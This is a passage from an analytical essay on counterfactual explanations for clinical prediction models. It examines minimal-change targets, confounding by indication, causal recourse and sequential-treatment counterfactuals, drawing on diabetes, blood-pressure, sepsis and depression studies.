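Lenatti and colleagues recognized that the nearest point lies just inside the edge of the low-risk region, so the change may do little for the patient, and an ordinary fluctuation in a blood test could move the patient back out. They shrank the region to exclude more of the people who went on to develop diabetes. In the test data, the original region wrongly included 36% of these people, and the shrunken region included 9%. The median changes needed to reach the shrunken region were as follows.

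| Patients | Fasting blood sugar (mmol/L) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | BMI | HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hypertension | −1.25 | −4.9 | −5.3 | +0.41 |
| Women without hypertension | −0.50 | −1.2 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Men with hypertension | −1.31 | −7.5 | −2.2 | +0.68 |
| Men without hypertension | −0.80 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +0.76 |

Some of these changes are not small. For a woman 1.65 m tall, 5.3 BMI points is about 14 kg. Others go the wrong way. For at least half of the women without hypertension, the nearest low-risk version of the patient was slightly heavier, and for a quarter of them its BMI was more than three points higher. Among men with hypertension, the median change in total cholesterol was a rise of 0.52 mmol/L. The search held some features fixed but did not restrict the direction in which the others could change.

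Lenatti and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use the targets to plan prevention and keep seeing the patient until the classifier puts them in the low-risk group. To check whether doctors would accept such targets, they surveyed seven clinicians, two of them in primary care.

One case was a 63-year-old woman with a fasting blood sugar of 6.2, a BMI of 28.7 and a systolic pressure of 133. Her targets were 4.5, 25 and 114, and all seven clinicians agreed that these were reasonable for reducing her risk of diabetes. The targets also lowered her HDL from 1.1 to 0.8, although HDL is the protective cholesterol. The other case was a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 44.1, whose target was 40. Three of the seven disagreed with his targets. The respondents thought a four-point reduction was too small to have an effect in a man with severe obesity.

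Lenatti and colleagues reply that four points is still 9% of his BMI, and that they were looking for changes a patient could make fairly soon. They also concede that the survey gave no time frame and that later versions should include clinical guidelines. Seven clinicians are too few to settle the matter, and they were not always right about risk. Four of them rated an 84-year-old woman's risk as minor, and she developed diabetes within a year. But the objection to the man's target does not depend on fine judgement, because the algorithm stops at the first point that counts as low risk, and a doctor treating severe obesity would want a lower BMI.

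### What the patient gains by reaching the boundary

The proximity principle came into machine learning with examples about loans, where stopping at the threshold makes sense because an applicant who barely qualifies still gets the money. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual explanation if the applicant met its terms in time. Without such a promise, Ferrario and Loi point out, a bank can retrain its model and again refuse an applicant who has met the explanation's terms. A hospital can't make this kind of promise about a stroke, and a patient who barely crosses the threshold gets a different label but only a slightly lower risk.

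The blood pressure patient shows how slight the gain can be. If we read his score of 0.6 as log-odds, the model puts his probability of uncontrolled blood pressure at 65%. Adding 15 mg of drug A brings the score to 0 and the probability to 50%, so the nearest counterfactual explanation changes the prediction to "controlled" while he still has an even chance of being uncontrolled. Lowering the probability to 20% requires a score of −1.39, which takes about 50 mg more of drug A than his current dose. He would then be on 70 mg, when the highest dose in the data is 40 mg.

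Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example has the same feature: the answers they print leave each woman with a risk score of 0.51.

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, worked out what happens when many people follow this kind of advice. They assume a classifier that makes as few errors as possible, so its boundary lies where the two classes are equally likely. Among 100 patients like ours, the model initially labels all of them uncontrolled and is wrong about 35 of them. If they all take the extra 15 mg and their true chances improve exactly as the model predicts, it labels them all controlled and is wrong about 50 of them. The paper proves that moving people to the boundary never reduces such a classifier's errors, and usually increases them, however effort is measured, as long as larger changes take more effort.

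If the change alters the model's inputs but not the patient's condition, the model is wrong about 65 of the 100. Fokkema and colleagues borrow the example of a patient who takes cough drops before a model checks their symptoms for Covid, which changes the prediction but not the infection.

The theorem is about the model's accuracy and does not show that the patients are worse off. If the drug works as predicted, 15 of the 100 benefit. The danger in a clinic is that a doctor who reads "controlled" may stop there while half of the patients still need treatment.

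The PREVENT threshold is 7.5%, far from 50%, so the result doesn't apply in this form. But the gain from crossing this threshold is also small. For the 62-year-old, it is about one fewer event per hundred such men over ten years.

### Distance and steps in treatment

A small distance matters only if it means a small effort or a small risk. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that the underlying assumption, that larger actions always mean larger distance and higher cost, holds only in restrictive settings. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain that scaling distance by the spread of values in the data does not help, because the spread among other people doesn't show what a change would take for a particular applicant. They argue that distance should be measured by the money, effort or time that the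 change requires.

Swapping drug A for a drug from another class takes one prescription, but its Gower distance, like that of starting a drug, depends on how the hospital records prescriptions. If the data have a single column for drug class, the swap adds 1 to the total before averaging. If each drug has its own yes-or-no column, it adds 2. If the columns hold doses in milligrams, stopping 20 mg of drug A adds 0.5 and starting the new drug at a quarter of its range adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Doubling drug A to 40 mg adds 0.5 in milligrams, so it can count as a slightly smaller step than the swap or a far smaller one, depending on the columns.

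A large clinical decision can also be a small change in distance. Starting a new drug at a twentieth of its dose range moves the treatment a tenth as far as doubling drug A, but it may be the bigger decision for the clinician, who has new side effects to explain and new interactions to check.

Distance is also a poor guide to how much a treatment does. *Blood pressure-lowering efficacy of antihypertensive drugs and their combinations* (2025) pooled 484 randomised trials with 104,176 participants, whose systolic pressure averaged 154 mmHg at the start. One drug at its standard dose lowered systolic pressure by 8.7 mmHg on average, and each doubling of the dose lowered it by only 1.5 mmHg more. Two drugs at standard doses lowered it by 14.9 mmHg. Adding a second drug therefore lowers pressure by a further 6.2 mmHg, about four times as much as doubling the dose of the first. *Maximizing blood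 pressure lowering effects*, a review, puts the ratio at about five.

If drug A is an average drug and 20 mg its standard dose, going to 35 mg would lower systolic pressure by about 1.2 mmHg. A single patient's readings vary by more than that from one visit to the next, so the doctor could not tell whether the new dose had caused a difference, although making this easier to tell was one of the reasons for keeping the change small. Even going to 70 mg would lower pressure by less than 3 mmHg. In the example's straight-line model, every extra milligram has the same benefit, but in the trials the benefit flattens out.

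The smaller numerical change is not clearly easier to tolerate either. According to the same review, combining drugs reduces adverse effects because each can stay at a lower dose. A doctor who wants to limit side effects may have good reason to choose the change that the algorithm ranks as farther away.

The 62-year-old's counterfactual explanation, a fall in systolic pressure from 138 to 127 mmHg, is the smallest sufficient change in his blood pressure, but it would take a fairly large change in treatment. In the trials, a single drug's effect was 1.3 mmHg smaller for every 10 mmHg lower the starting pressure was. On average, one standard-dose drug would take him from 138 to about 131. Reaching 127 by raising the dose alone would take roughly eight times the standard dose on these averages, so adding a second drug or changing his diet is more realistic. The trials lasted 26 weeks at most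 and the drugs differed considerably, so these figures are only a guide.

With other drugs, a small step can be dangerous. Digoxin, a heart drug, comes in tablets of 0.125 and 0.25 mg, and its effective dose is close to its toxic dose. Without scaling, the distance for doubling the dose from 0.125 to 0.25 mg is less than a hundredth of the distance for adding 15 mg of drug A. Dividing by the spread of doses makes the two distances comparable in size, but the spread measures how much doctors vary the dose, not how harmful a wrong dose would be.

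Barocas and colleagues add that people rarely hit a target exactly. If a model's risk falls and then rises again as a feature increases, someone who overshoots may end up worse off than before. They also note that one action usually changes several features. Thiazides, which are commonly used to lower blood pressure, can also raise blood sugar, so an explanation that lowers blood pressure and keeps everything else constant may describe a state that the prescription cannot produce. This also makes it harder to trace an effect to one change, since changing one drug can change several features.

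### Close to the patient, unlike any patient

The claim that small changes stay near patients the model has seen is partly right. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, using a classifier of iris flowers with two measurements. Their "proximity" means closeness to real examples of the target class, which is nearer to what most papers call plausibility. Their score divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real example by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour, so a score around 1 is normal. For one flower, a method that looks for the closest counterfactual scored 0.82. A method that moves as deep into the other class as a distance limit allows scored 12.98, which means its counterfactual was far from any real flower.

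They then tuned the classifier so that it created small regions containing no training examples. When a flower lay near such a region, both methods returned a counterfactual inside it, because that was the closest one available. In this test, 17.8% of the counterfactuals could not be connected to a real example through points with the same prediction.

Proximity and plausibility can also conflict when the classifier is sound. There are often few people between a group of sick people and a group of healthy ones, and the smallest change that alters the prediction produces a case that falls between them. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) shows this with electrical recordings of the heart. One method, Glacier, made the subtlest changes to the original recording but did not reproduce the peak typical of the target class. Two others reproduced it, and the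 paper's own method accepts a larger distance from the original to get realistic shapes. A cardiologist would learn from the peak what the model associates with the other class, but could miss this in the closest counterfactual.

Lenatti and colleagues' results are harder to interpret on this point. They report that a simple classifier could tell their counterfactuals from real high-risk patients 97% of the time, and take this as a good sign. But the classifier would also succeed if the counterfactuals resembled no real patients, high-risk or low-risk.

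For treatments, a check against records of similar patients is more useful than distance. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (2022) treats a what-if question as plausible for a group of similar patients only if the altered feature occurs in that group at a rate within a chosen range. If everyone or no one in the group has the feature, the records cannot support the question. Lenatti and colleagues note that doctors avoid metformin, a diabetes drug, in patients with kidney or liver disease or heart failure. Adding metformin changes only one entry in any patient's record, but few or no patients with failing kidneys will have that entry, so the check would flag the change for them.

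### What a defender of proximity can change

One way to answer the objection about the boundary is to aim for a risk below the threshold, as Lenatti and colleagues do with their shrunken region. Among the 475 patients they could compare, the shrunken region produced significantly different changes in blood pressure and BMI from the original region in three of the four patient groups, but not in fasting blood sugar. However, it yielded a counterfactual for only 65% of the high-risk patients they applied it to, compared with 99.6% for the original region. The target is also so strict that more than two thirds of the test patients who stayed free of diabetes did not meet it.

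For the blood pressure patient, if the target is 20% and every feature must stay within the range in the data, the nearest answer raises drug A to its maximum of 40 mg, cuts salt from 10 g to 3 g, and adds 1.4 mg of drug B. The distance is about 6.2 MADs, against 1.5 for the answer at the boundary. This answer shows more accurately what it would take to control his blood pressure, but it is not a minimal change, and the doctor could not attribute the result to any one part of it.

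*Ada-WHIPS*, a method for explaining one type of tree-based model in health data, drops the requirement that a counterfactual change the predicted class. The user sets a tolerance, and any change to the inputs that weakens the prediction by more than that amount counts as a counterfactual. This suits clinical decisions better than a single threshold does, because a fall from high to low confidence in a risk score may be enough for a doctor to order more tests or choose a milder treatment. However, someone has to justify the tolerance.

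A second remedy is to let clinicians set a penalty for each change. Suppose our patient's ankles swell on drug A and he eats most of his meals in a canteen. His doctor might set the penalty at 3 for each extra 10 mg of drug A, 1 for each extra 2 mg of drug B, and 3 for each 2 g cut in salt. The total penalty for crossing the threshold is then 4.5 with drug A, 6 with salt and 3 with drug B, so the nearest answer becomes 6 mg more of drug B. That change suits this man better, but it still leaves him at a 50% probability. Penalties affect which point on the boundary the search finds, and Fokkema and colleagues' theorem covers any penalty that rises with the size of the change, so this remedy has to be combined with the first.

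Barocas and colleagues, with lenders in mind, doubt that a decision maker can know how burdensome each change would be, since this differs from person to person and learning it means prying into people's lives. They also observe that nobody considers hiring a lawyer a loss of autonomy, even though it means handing over private information, and that lawyers have a duty to act in the client's interest. A doctor is in much the same position, and already asks about side effects and meals. But an appointment is too short to work out how burdensome it would be to change each of thirty features. Fixed limits on each feature take less work, but *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, which limits how far each blood marker may move, cites a 2025 review that describes clinically validated ranges as an open problem.

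The distance between regimens could instead be based on their expected effect in trials. *Blood pressure-lowering efficacy of antihypertensive drugs and their combinations* classes a regimen as low intensity if it lowers systolic pressure by less than 10 mmHg, moderate if by 10 to 19, and high if by 20 or more. This distance would at least treat a doubled dose as the minor step it usually is, but it would leave out side effects.

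Wachter and colleagues originally proposed offering several options as a remedy, because the most useful one depends on which features a person can change. This fits medicine well in one respect, because a patient may face several risks. Lenatti and colleagues found that diabetes was not the most urgent problem for some patients. Someone with very high LDL cholesterol, for example, may need to reduce the risk of a heart attack first. They suggest generating separate counterfactuals for different risks.

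But in a comparison of eight algorithms on 140 data sets, *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* found that more varied sets of counterfactuals tended to be less plausible, especially where features depend strongly on one another, as blood pressure, weight and blood sugar do. Someone also has to choose from a long list. When too many options remain, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* recommends choosing automatically with the ideal point method, which requires no preferences from the user. This seems poorly suited to treatment decisions, since the preferences of the patient and the doctor are the reason for offering options.

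The options could instead differ in how much of the treatment they change. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) replays the course of a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose condition became catastrophic. A computed treatment policy can change at most k of the decisions about antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. With k at zero, the patient deteriorates as before. As k rises, more of the 200 simulated replays end with vital signs in the normal range. The researchers know the rules that determine how simulated patients respond, and no hospital has such knowledge of real patients. But a doctor who saw such a series could weigh each further change against the improvement it brought, and would not have to accept the smallest change that reverses the model's prediction.

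## Why a reversed prediction is not yet a better outcome

A stricter target or a penalty for each feature changes which input the search returns, but the search still has no information about outcomes beyond the model's predictions. To conclude from a changed prediction that the patient would be healthier, we need to know why the patients in the data got the treatments they did.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

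In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low, and doctors give vasopressors to raise it. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 such patients, and its doctors mostly keep the higher dose for severe cases.

| | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate shock | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 1 of 20 died (5%) |
| Severe shock | 12 of 20 died (60%) | 40 of 80 died (50%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 41 of 100 died (41%) |

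The higher dose lowers the death rate in both groups. In the bottom row, though, twice as many patients died on it, because 80 of the 100 who got it had severe shock. This is confounding by indication, where the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, so harm caused by the illness appears to be caused by the treatment.

Suppose a model uses the dose but not the severity, and flags any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 35%. For a patient with severe shock, it predicts 41% on the higher dose and 20% on the lower one. Switching to the lower dose is therefore a valid counterfactual explanation, and it changes only one feature, which a doctor can control. But a doctor who followed it would raise the patient's real risk of death from 50% to 60%.

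If the model also includes severity as an input, it predicts 60% for this patient on the lower dose, so cutting the dose no longer reverses the prediction. The only valid counterfactual is then a patient with moderate shock, which is correct, but a doctor can't prescribe a change in severity.

But hospitals rarely measure severity that well. If the records mislabel a quarter of the patients at random, then among those recorded as severe, 31% die on the lower dose and 47% on the higher one. The search returns the lower dose again, even though the model now has a severity feature.

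In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated how much confounding by indication can distort a treatment's estimated effect in patients on ventilators. Their hypothetical treatment had an odds ratio for death of 0.6, which lowers a typical patient's risk of dying from 35% to 24%. When 85% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk patients got the treatment, the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.6, so a life-saving treatment looked clearly harmful. When the split was 60% and 30%, the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.0, so the treatment appeared to have no effect.

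They then adjusted for severity with scores of varying accuracy, measured by the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a patient who dies above one who survives. In their main population, an AUROC of 0.76 was generally enough to avoid wrong conclusions, but a population with a few very sick patients among many mild cases needed 0.85. Some intensive-care scores do better than that overall, but they can be less accurate for particular groups of patients.

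Larger studies falsely reported harm more often. With a score at 0.70 and a treatment that had no effect, about half of the mildly confounded studies of 1,000 patients reported significant harm, as did all of those with 10,000 patients. A prediction model trained on a very large hospital database can therefore estimate an association very precisely even when the drug does not cause it.

The same pattern appears in real patient records. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* reports that 38.1% of patients on norepinephrine alone, the usual first vasopressor, died in hospital, against 53.8% of those who also got vasopressin. Mortality was higher with vasopressin even though the comparison was biased in its favour, because patients who died before they could get a second drug counted as deaths on norepinephrine alone. But *Angiotensin II, conventional vasopressor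 therapy, and mortality in shock* explains that most clinicians add vasopressors in a set order, so patients on a second or third one tend to be sicker.

The problem also occurs outside intensive care. Doctors often start insulin late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that insulin can then seem to cause heart attacks. If a model predicts a heart attack for a patient on insulin, the nearest counterfactual might be the same patient without insulin. The 62-year-old man's PREVENT risk rose for a similar reason when we changed his entry for blood-pressure drugs to yes.

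### What a treatment effect requires

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to learn what the dose does. If a coin toss decided the dose for each of the 200 patients, severity could not influence it, and we would expect about 35% to die on the lower dose and 27.5% on the higher. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe this as a step up from association to intervention. The next step is to counterfactuals, which concern unobserved cases. A model that learns from routine records starts at the lowest step, association.

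Without a trial, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, arrows run from severity to dose, from severity to death, and from dose to death. Given this graph, the analyst should compare the doses within each severity group and then average over the groups, which gives the same 35% and 27.5%. Drawing the graph takes medical knowledge as much as data, including details such as when severity was recorded. If the nurses recorded it after the drug had started working, adjusting for it would hide part of the drug's benefit.

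The records must also contain every important common cause of treatment and outcome. A variable that only predicts treatment is not a confounder, as *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) points out. If one doctor on the rota prefers higher doses but otherwise gives the same care, the rota predicts the dose without confounding its effect on the outcome. Nobody can verify from the records alone that they include every important common cause. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* matched patients on what the database contained, but acknowledged that those on high doses of norepinephrine may have died more often because they were sicker.

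Finally, the treatments must overlap, meaning that similar patients sometimes received one and sometimes the other. If all 100 patients with severe shock had received the higher dose, a model would still predict their outcomes on the lower dose by extrapolating from patients with moderate shock.

Most algorithms that search for the nearest input check none of this. A systematic review by Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the major ones have no basis in causal theory and can return spurious correlations. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* explicitly omits a causal model because one is difficult to build, and reduces the problem to a yes-or-no classification. That is reasonable for explaining a classifier but a poor way to plan treatment.

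Boge and Mosig find counterfactual explanations attractive partly because someone could in theory make the suggested change and see whether the disease status changes as predicted. They add that this is rarely possible, since nobody can alter a patient's age or change one metabolic factor in isolation. A dose is easier to change, but a patient takes only one dose at a time, so a fair test has to compare groups of patients, as a trial does.

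### When one change moves other features

Even if there were no confounding and the model had every treatment effect right, the nearest input that reverses the prediction could still be a bad guide to action, because one change can cause others. For example, a thiazide lowers blood pressure but raises blood sugar. Causal recourse accounts for this by using a causal model to work out the consequences of each action and looking for the smallest action that reverses the prediction.

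*Algorithmic Recourse* illustrates this with a loan. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the bank lends if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But the applicant saves 30% of any extra salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is just enough to qualify. By the paper's measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000, although it leaves the applicant farther from the starting point.

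The same thing can happen to the blood pressure patient, whose nearest counterfactual explanation was 15 mg more of drug A. Suppose the model also uses his weight, which has a MAD of 5 kg, and adds 0.06 to the score for each kilogram. Each gram of salt he cuts from his diet lowers his weight by 1 kg, and each extra 10 mg of drug A adds 1 kg through fluid retention.

| Action | Size of the action in MADs | Score if weight stays the same | Score once weight responds |
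|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg more of drug A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 g less salt | 2 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 2.9 g less salt | 1.43 | 0.17 | 0 |

The nearest counterfactual fails because the fluid leaves him just above the threshold of 0. The smallest action that works is to eat 2.9 g less salt. This also lowers his weight by 2.9 kg, so he ends up 2 MADs from where he started, farther than the 15 mg of drug A would have moved him in the counterfactual. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) compares the difference to looking for shelter in the mountains, where the closest refuge in a straight line may not be the quickest to reach.

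*Algorithmic Recourse* proves that copying the changes in a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the changed features have no effects on other features. It also proves that the lowest-effort intervention never takes more effort than copying a counterfactual that does work. In a German credit data set, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man required waiting six years, while a search that accounted for causal effects recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less. For 50 rejected applicants, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice with one type of model, and 65% more with another. The researchers chose the formula for effort and estimated the causal links by linear regression, so these figures show that the two kinds of advice differ, but not that applicants would find the causal advice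 easier.

The paper also separates features that someone can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. In practice, blood pressure is the second kind, because a doctor can't set the 62-year-old man's systolic pressure to 127 and can only prescribe a drug and wait. A drug also acts alongside the body's own regulation. The paper's example is insulin, which adds to the patient's blood insulin while the body goes on regulating it.

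All this assumes that the causal model is known and has no hidden common causes. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true model as unknown, which is closer to clinical practice.

### Changing at most k decisions

Treatment usually takes more than one decision, and early decisions affect which later ones make sense. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) makes a similar point about recordings, where changing a past value can make the later values implausible. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) start from the sequence of actions in a patient's treatment and look for the sequence with the best expected outcome among those that differ from it in at most k actions. They measure proximity by the number of changed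 actions, regardless of the size of each change.

They describe treatment as a Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in some state, the clinician takes an action, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step earns a reward, which is higher in healthier states, and the outcome is the sum of the rewards.

To replay one patient's course, Tsirtsis and colleagues need more than the probability of each next state. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in a certain state improve after a therapy session on theme A, and 50 of 100 after one on theme B. If a patient had theme A and did not improve, that outcome changes the estimated chance that theme B would have worked, so we can't simply use 50%. They use a causal model called Gumbel-max, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each next state's probability and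 selects the state with the highest total. Their method keeps only the random numbers consistent with what happened and reuses them for the other action. In this model, everyone who improves with theme A would also have improved with theme B. The 10 extra successes therefore come from the 60 who did not improve with theme A, so the patient's chance is 10 in 60, or about 17%.

The algorithm works backwards from the last session, where it finds the best action in every state, both with and without a change still available. For the session before, it compares keeping the actual theme, which saves all remaining changes for later, with switching to the best alternative theme, which uses one. It repeats this comparison back to the first session. The result is a rule for what to do in each state at each session, given how many changes remain, found without listing every sequence.

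Tsirtsis and colleagues applied it to 73 patients with mild to moderate depression who had cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial. Each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five severity levels, taken from a questionnaire the patient filled in at each session. The action was one of 11 themes, such as behavioural activation, which includes planning pleasant activities, or cognitive restructuring, which examines habitual thoughts.

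With up to three changed sessions, most patients gained little. The average outcome improved by more than 3% for 20% of them. A patient with mild depression throughout 20 sessions has a total of 80 points, so 3% is one level better in two or three sessions. Allowing more changes raised the average only slightly.

The suggested changes were usually concentrated in a few sessions, often near the beginning or end of therapy. For one patient, whose average outcome improved by 9.5%, they clustered at three points. At the earliest, when the depression was getting worse again after a partial recovery, the algorithm consistently replaced cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial thought this sensible, because restructuring is very hard to do with someone who is severely depressed. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of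 one recommendation.

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in hindsight. But the small gains they found could also mean that the choice of theme matters little, or that the data are too thin to show that it matters. They had at most 1,460 sessions to estimate what happens in 55 combinations of state and theme, and they started by assuming that patients mostly stay at their severity level or move by one. They also excluded any theme that no therapist had used at a given level. This sensibly avoids guessing the effects of themes without data, but it also prevents the algorithm from finding a better theme that every therapist had overlooked at that level.

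### Sepsis, and drugs that follow severity

Five levels of severity are too coarse for intensive care, where blood pressure and other vital signs vary continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extended the method to such data. They proved the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They solve it with A*, a search algorithm that extends the most promising partial sequence at each step. It ranks sequences by the reward so far plus an estimate of the remaining reward that is never too low, so it cannot discard the best sequence.

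One study used the records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of vasopressor with five levels of intravenous fluid, and the outcome was the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. With three changes allowed, the median patient's total score improved by 5%. For 176 patients, about 1%, it improved by at least 15%. In one such case, the better sequence gave more fluid early and replaced some of the later fluid with vasopressors.

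In both data sets, loosening the limit brought smaller and smaller gains. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting minimal change, because a few changed decisions capture much of any improvement the model predicts. But researchers set the limit k themselves, so a short list of changes in the output is not evidence that short lists are best.

The sepsis result also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. The causal model uses 13 features, but the doctor also sees how the patient looks and responds, and may raise the dose for reasons not recorded in those features. The choice of outcome is another problem, because the standard SOFA score gives points for higher vasopressor doses, so a lower dose can improve the score without any change in the patient. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest passing the patients with the largest predicted gains to experts for review, which seems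 the right use for these results.

In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the records of more than 300,000 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. It predicts the next diagnosis, test result or prescription, much as a language model predicts the next word. They took patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, raised their age or one of two blood values rather than changing their treatment, and simulated the following week 256 times for each version.

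In the simulation, higher C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, led to more deaths and more prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Higher creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, led to more deaths and fewer prescriptions. Both patterns agree with clinical knowledge. Raising patients' age had no consistent effect on prescriptions or length of stay.

The software could just as easily have simulated a changed prescription, but Akagi and colleagues left treatment choices out because simulating them requires robust causal modelling, and because researchers have no widely accepted way to evaluate such simulations. In their results, the model has learned that patients with more inflammation get remdesivir more often and also die more often. Adding remdesivir to a timeline could therefore make the simulated patient look sicker, regardless of the drug's actual effect.

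### How much depends on the assumed causal model

Even without confounding, the 17% in the therapy example would be uncertain, because it assumes that theme B helps everyone whom theme A helps. If the themes instead help entirely different people, all 50 patients who improve with theme B are among the 60 who do not improve with theme A, and our patient's chance is 50 in 60, or 83%. Under both assumptions, 40 of 100 patients improve with A and 50 with B, so even a very large randomised trial of the two themes could not show which assumption is correct.

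Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, respond by calculating the whole range of probabilities that fit the data. They add two assumptions to rule out odd cases. One is that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay. In the therapy example, the assumptions narrow the range to 17–50%. They then choose the sequence of actions with the best worst case. In a simulated sepsis ward, the average worst-case score of these sequences was 1,660, against −85 for sequences that relied on Gumbel-max alone.

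*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with counting changed decisions. Even after the replayed patient's course changes, the limit k forces most actions to match the original ones. A patient who recovers early in the replay may keep getting the doses that doctors chose when the real patient was much sicker. If the replay moves far enough from the patient's actual record, the record stops affecting the probabilities, and the result is an average forecast for anyone in that state. Kazemi and colleagues remove actions that lead to such states, but they loosen this rule where it would tie the replay to a course that ended badly.

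Uncertainty about the causal model is thus a reason to prefer small changes, independent of the distance between features. We know what happened under the actual treatment, and each departure from it adds guesswork. In Lally and colleagues' simulation, when a patient had narrowly avoided catastrophe, the cautious method kept to the treatment the patient had received. When the patient's course had been catastrophic, the method had to depart from that treatment to have any chance of improving the outcome, and even then it could not reliably improve it.

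## Tests on patient records without clinicians

Most papers that propose counterfactual explanations for medicine test them on stored patient records. Researchers train a prediction model on some of the records, compute counterfactuals for other patients, and score the results for validity, proximity and sparsity. This saves time and money because no clinician has to review the results, but the tests only assume that clinicians prefer smaller changes.

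### Preventing high blood sugar after meals

Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues (2025), in *GlyTwin*, generated counterfactuals for people with type 1 diabetes. Fifty patients of the Mayo Clinic in Arizona each provided about 26 days of data from an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. This gave 2,672 usable meals, and the patient's blood sugar went too high after 1,220 of them. A small neural network predicted high blood sugar after a meal from eleven features, with 83% accuracy. The counterfactual search could change four of these features: the amount of carbohydrate, the insulin dose, the time between insulin and meal, and the blood sugar before eating.

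A counterfactual may reverse a network's prediction merely by exploiting the network's mistakes. To check for this, Arefeen and colleagues trained a second model of a different type on the same kind of records, and counted a counterfactual as valid only if the second model also predicted normal blood sugar. They also tested the counterfactuals in LoopInsighT1, a simulator that uses equations for how the body absorbs carbohydrate and insulin.

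| Method | Valid in second model | Valid in simulator | Distance | Features changed | Off-limits features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlyTwin | 86% | 90% | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GlyTwin, insulin only earlier | 86% | 87% | 0.302 | 2.3 | 0 |
| DiCE | 85% | 86% | 0.243 | 1.7 | 0 |
| NICE | 79% | 84% | 0.111 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| CFNOW | 70% | 77% | 0.078 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| OptBinning | 20% | 44% | 0.309 | 3.1 | 0 |

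CFNOW, a greedy search method, produced the counterfactuals closest to the original meals, but they were valid less often than those from GlyTwin, DiCE or NICE. It treated every feature as changeable and mostly altered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. Patients can't change their HbA1c before a meal, so the small changes CFNOW proposed are of no use to them.

For 23 of 130 high-sugar meals, the unrestricted version of GlyTwin suggested taking insulin five or ten minutes later, although late insulin is a common cause of high blood sugar after meals. Arefeen and colleagues suspect that the delay avoids several doses close together. When they let GlyTwin move insulin only earlier, validity in the second model stayed the same and the distance rose by half. Many doctors would probably prefer this restricted version despite its worse proximity score.

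The timing suggestions are also more precise than the data allow. The records do not show when people ate, so the team assumed each meal came 72 minutes before the peak in blood sugar, although the time to the peak varies by about 23 minutes. A five-minute change in insulin timing is well within that error.

GlyTwin stops searching when the network gives a meal a 60% chance of a normal result. When the target was 75%, validity in the second model reached 90%, but the suggestions were farther from the original meals. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* found a similar trade-off between methods. On one standard set of curves, the Glacier method changed the original less than half as much as the paper's own method (a total change of 4.1 versus 9.9), but it reversed the prediction only 36% of the time.

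In one GlyTwin example, a patient could avoid high blood sugar by taking two more units of insulin, by taking one more unit and waiting until her blood sugar falls to 130 mg/dL, or by taking no extra insulin and waiting until it falls to 110. For a doctor, these options differ mainly in the risk that the extra insulin pushes her blood sugar too low. The network cannot detect this risk because it has only two classes, high and normal. The simulator can, because it requires blood sugar to stay in the target range, and one suggestion in ten failed that test. GlyTwin also does not account for insulin still active from earlier doses, which an endocrinologist would ask about before agreeing to more.

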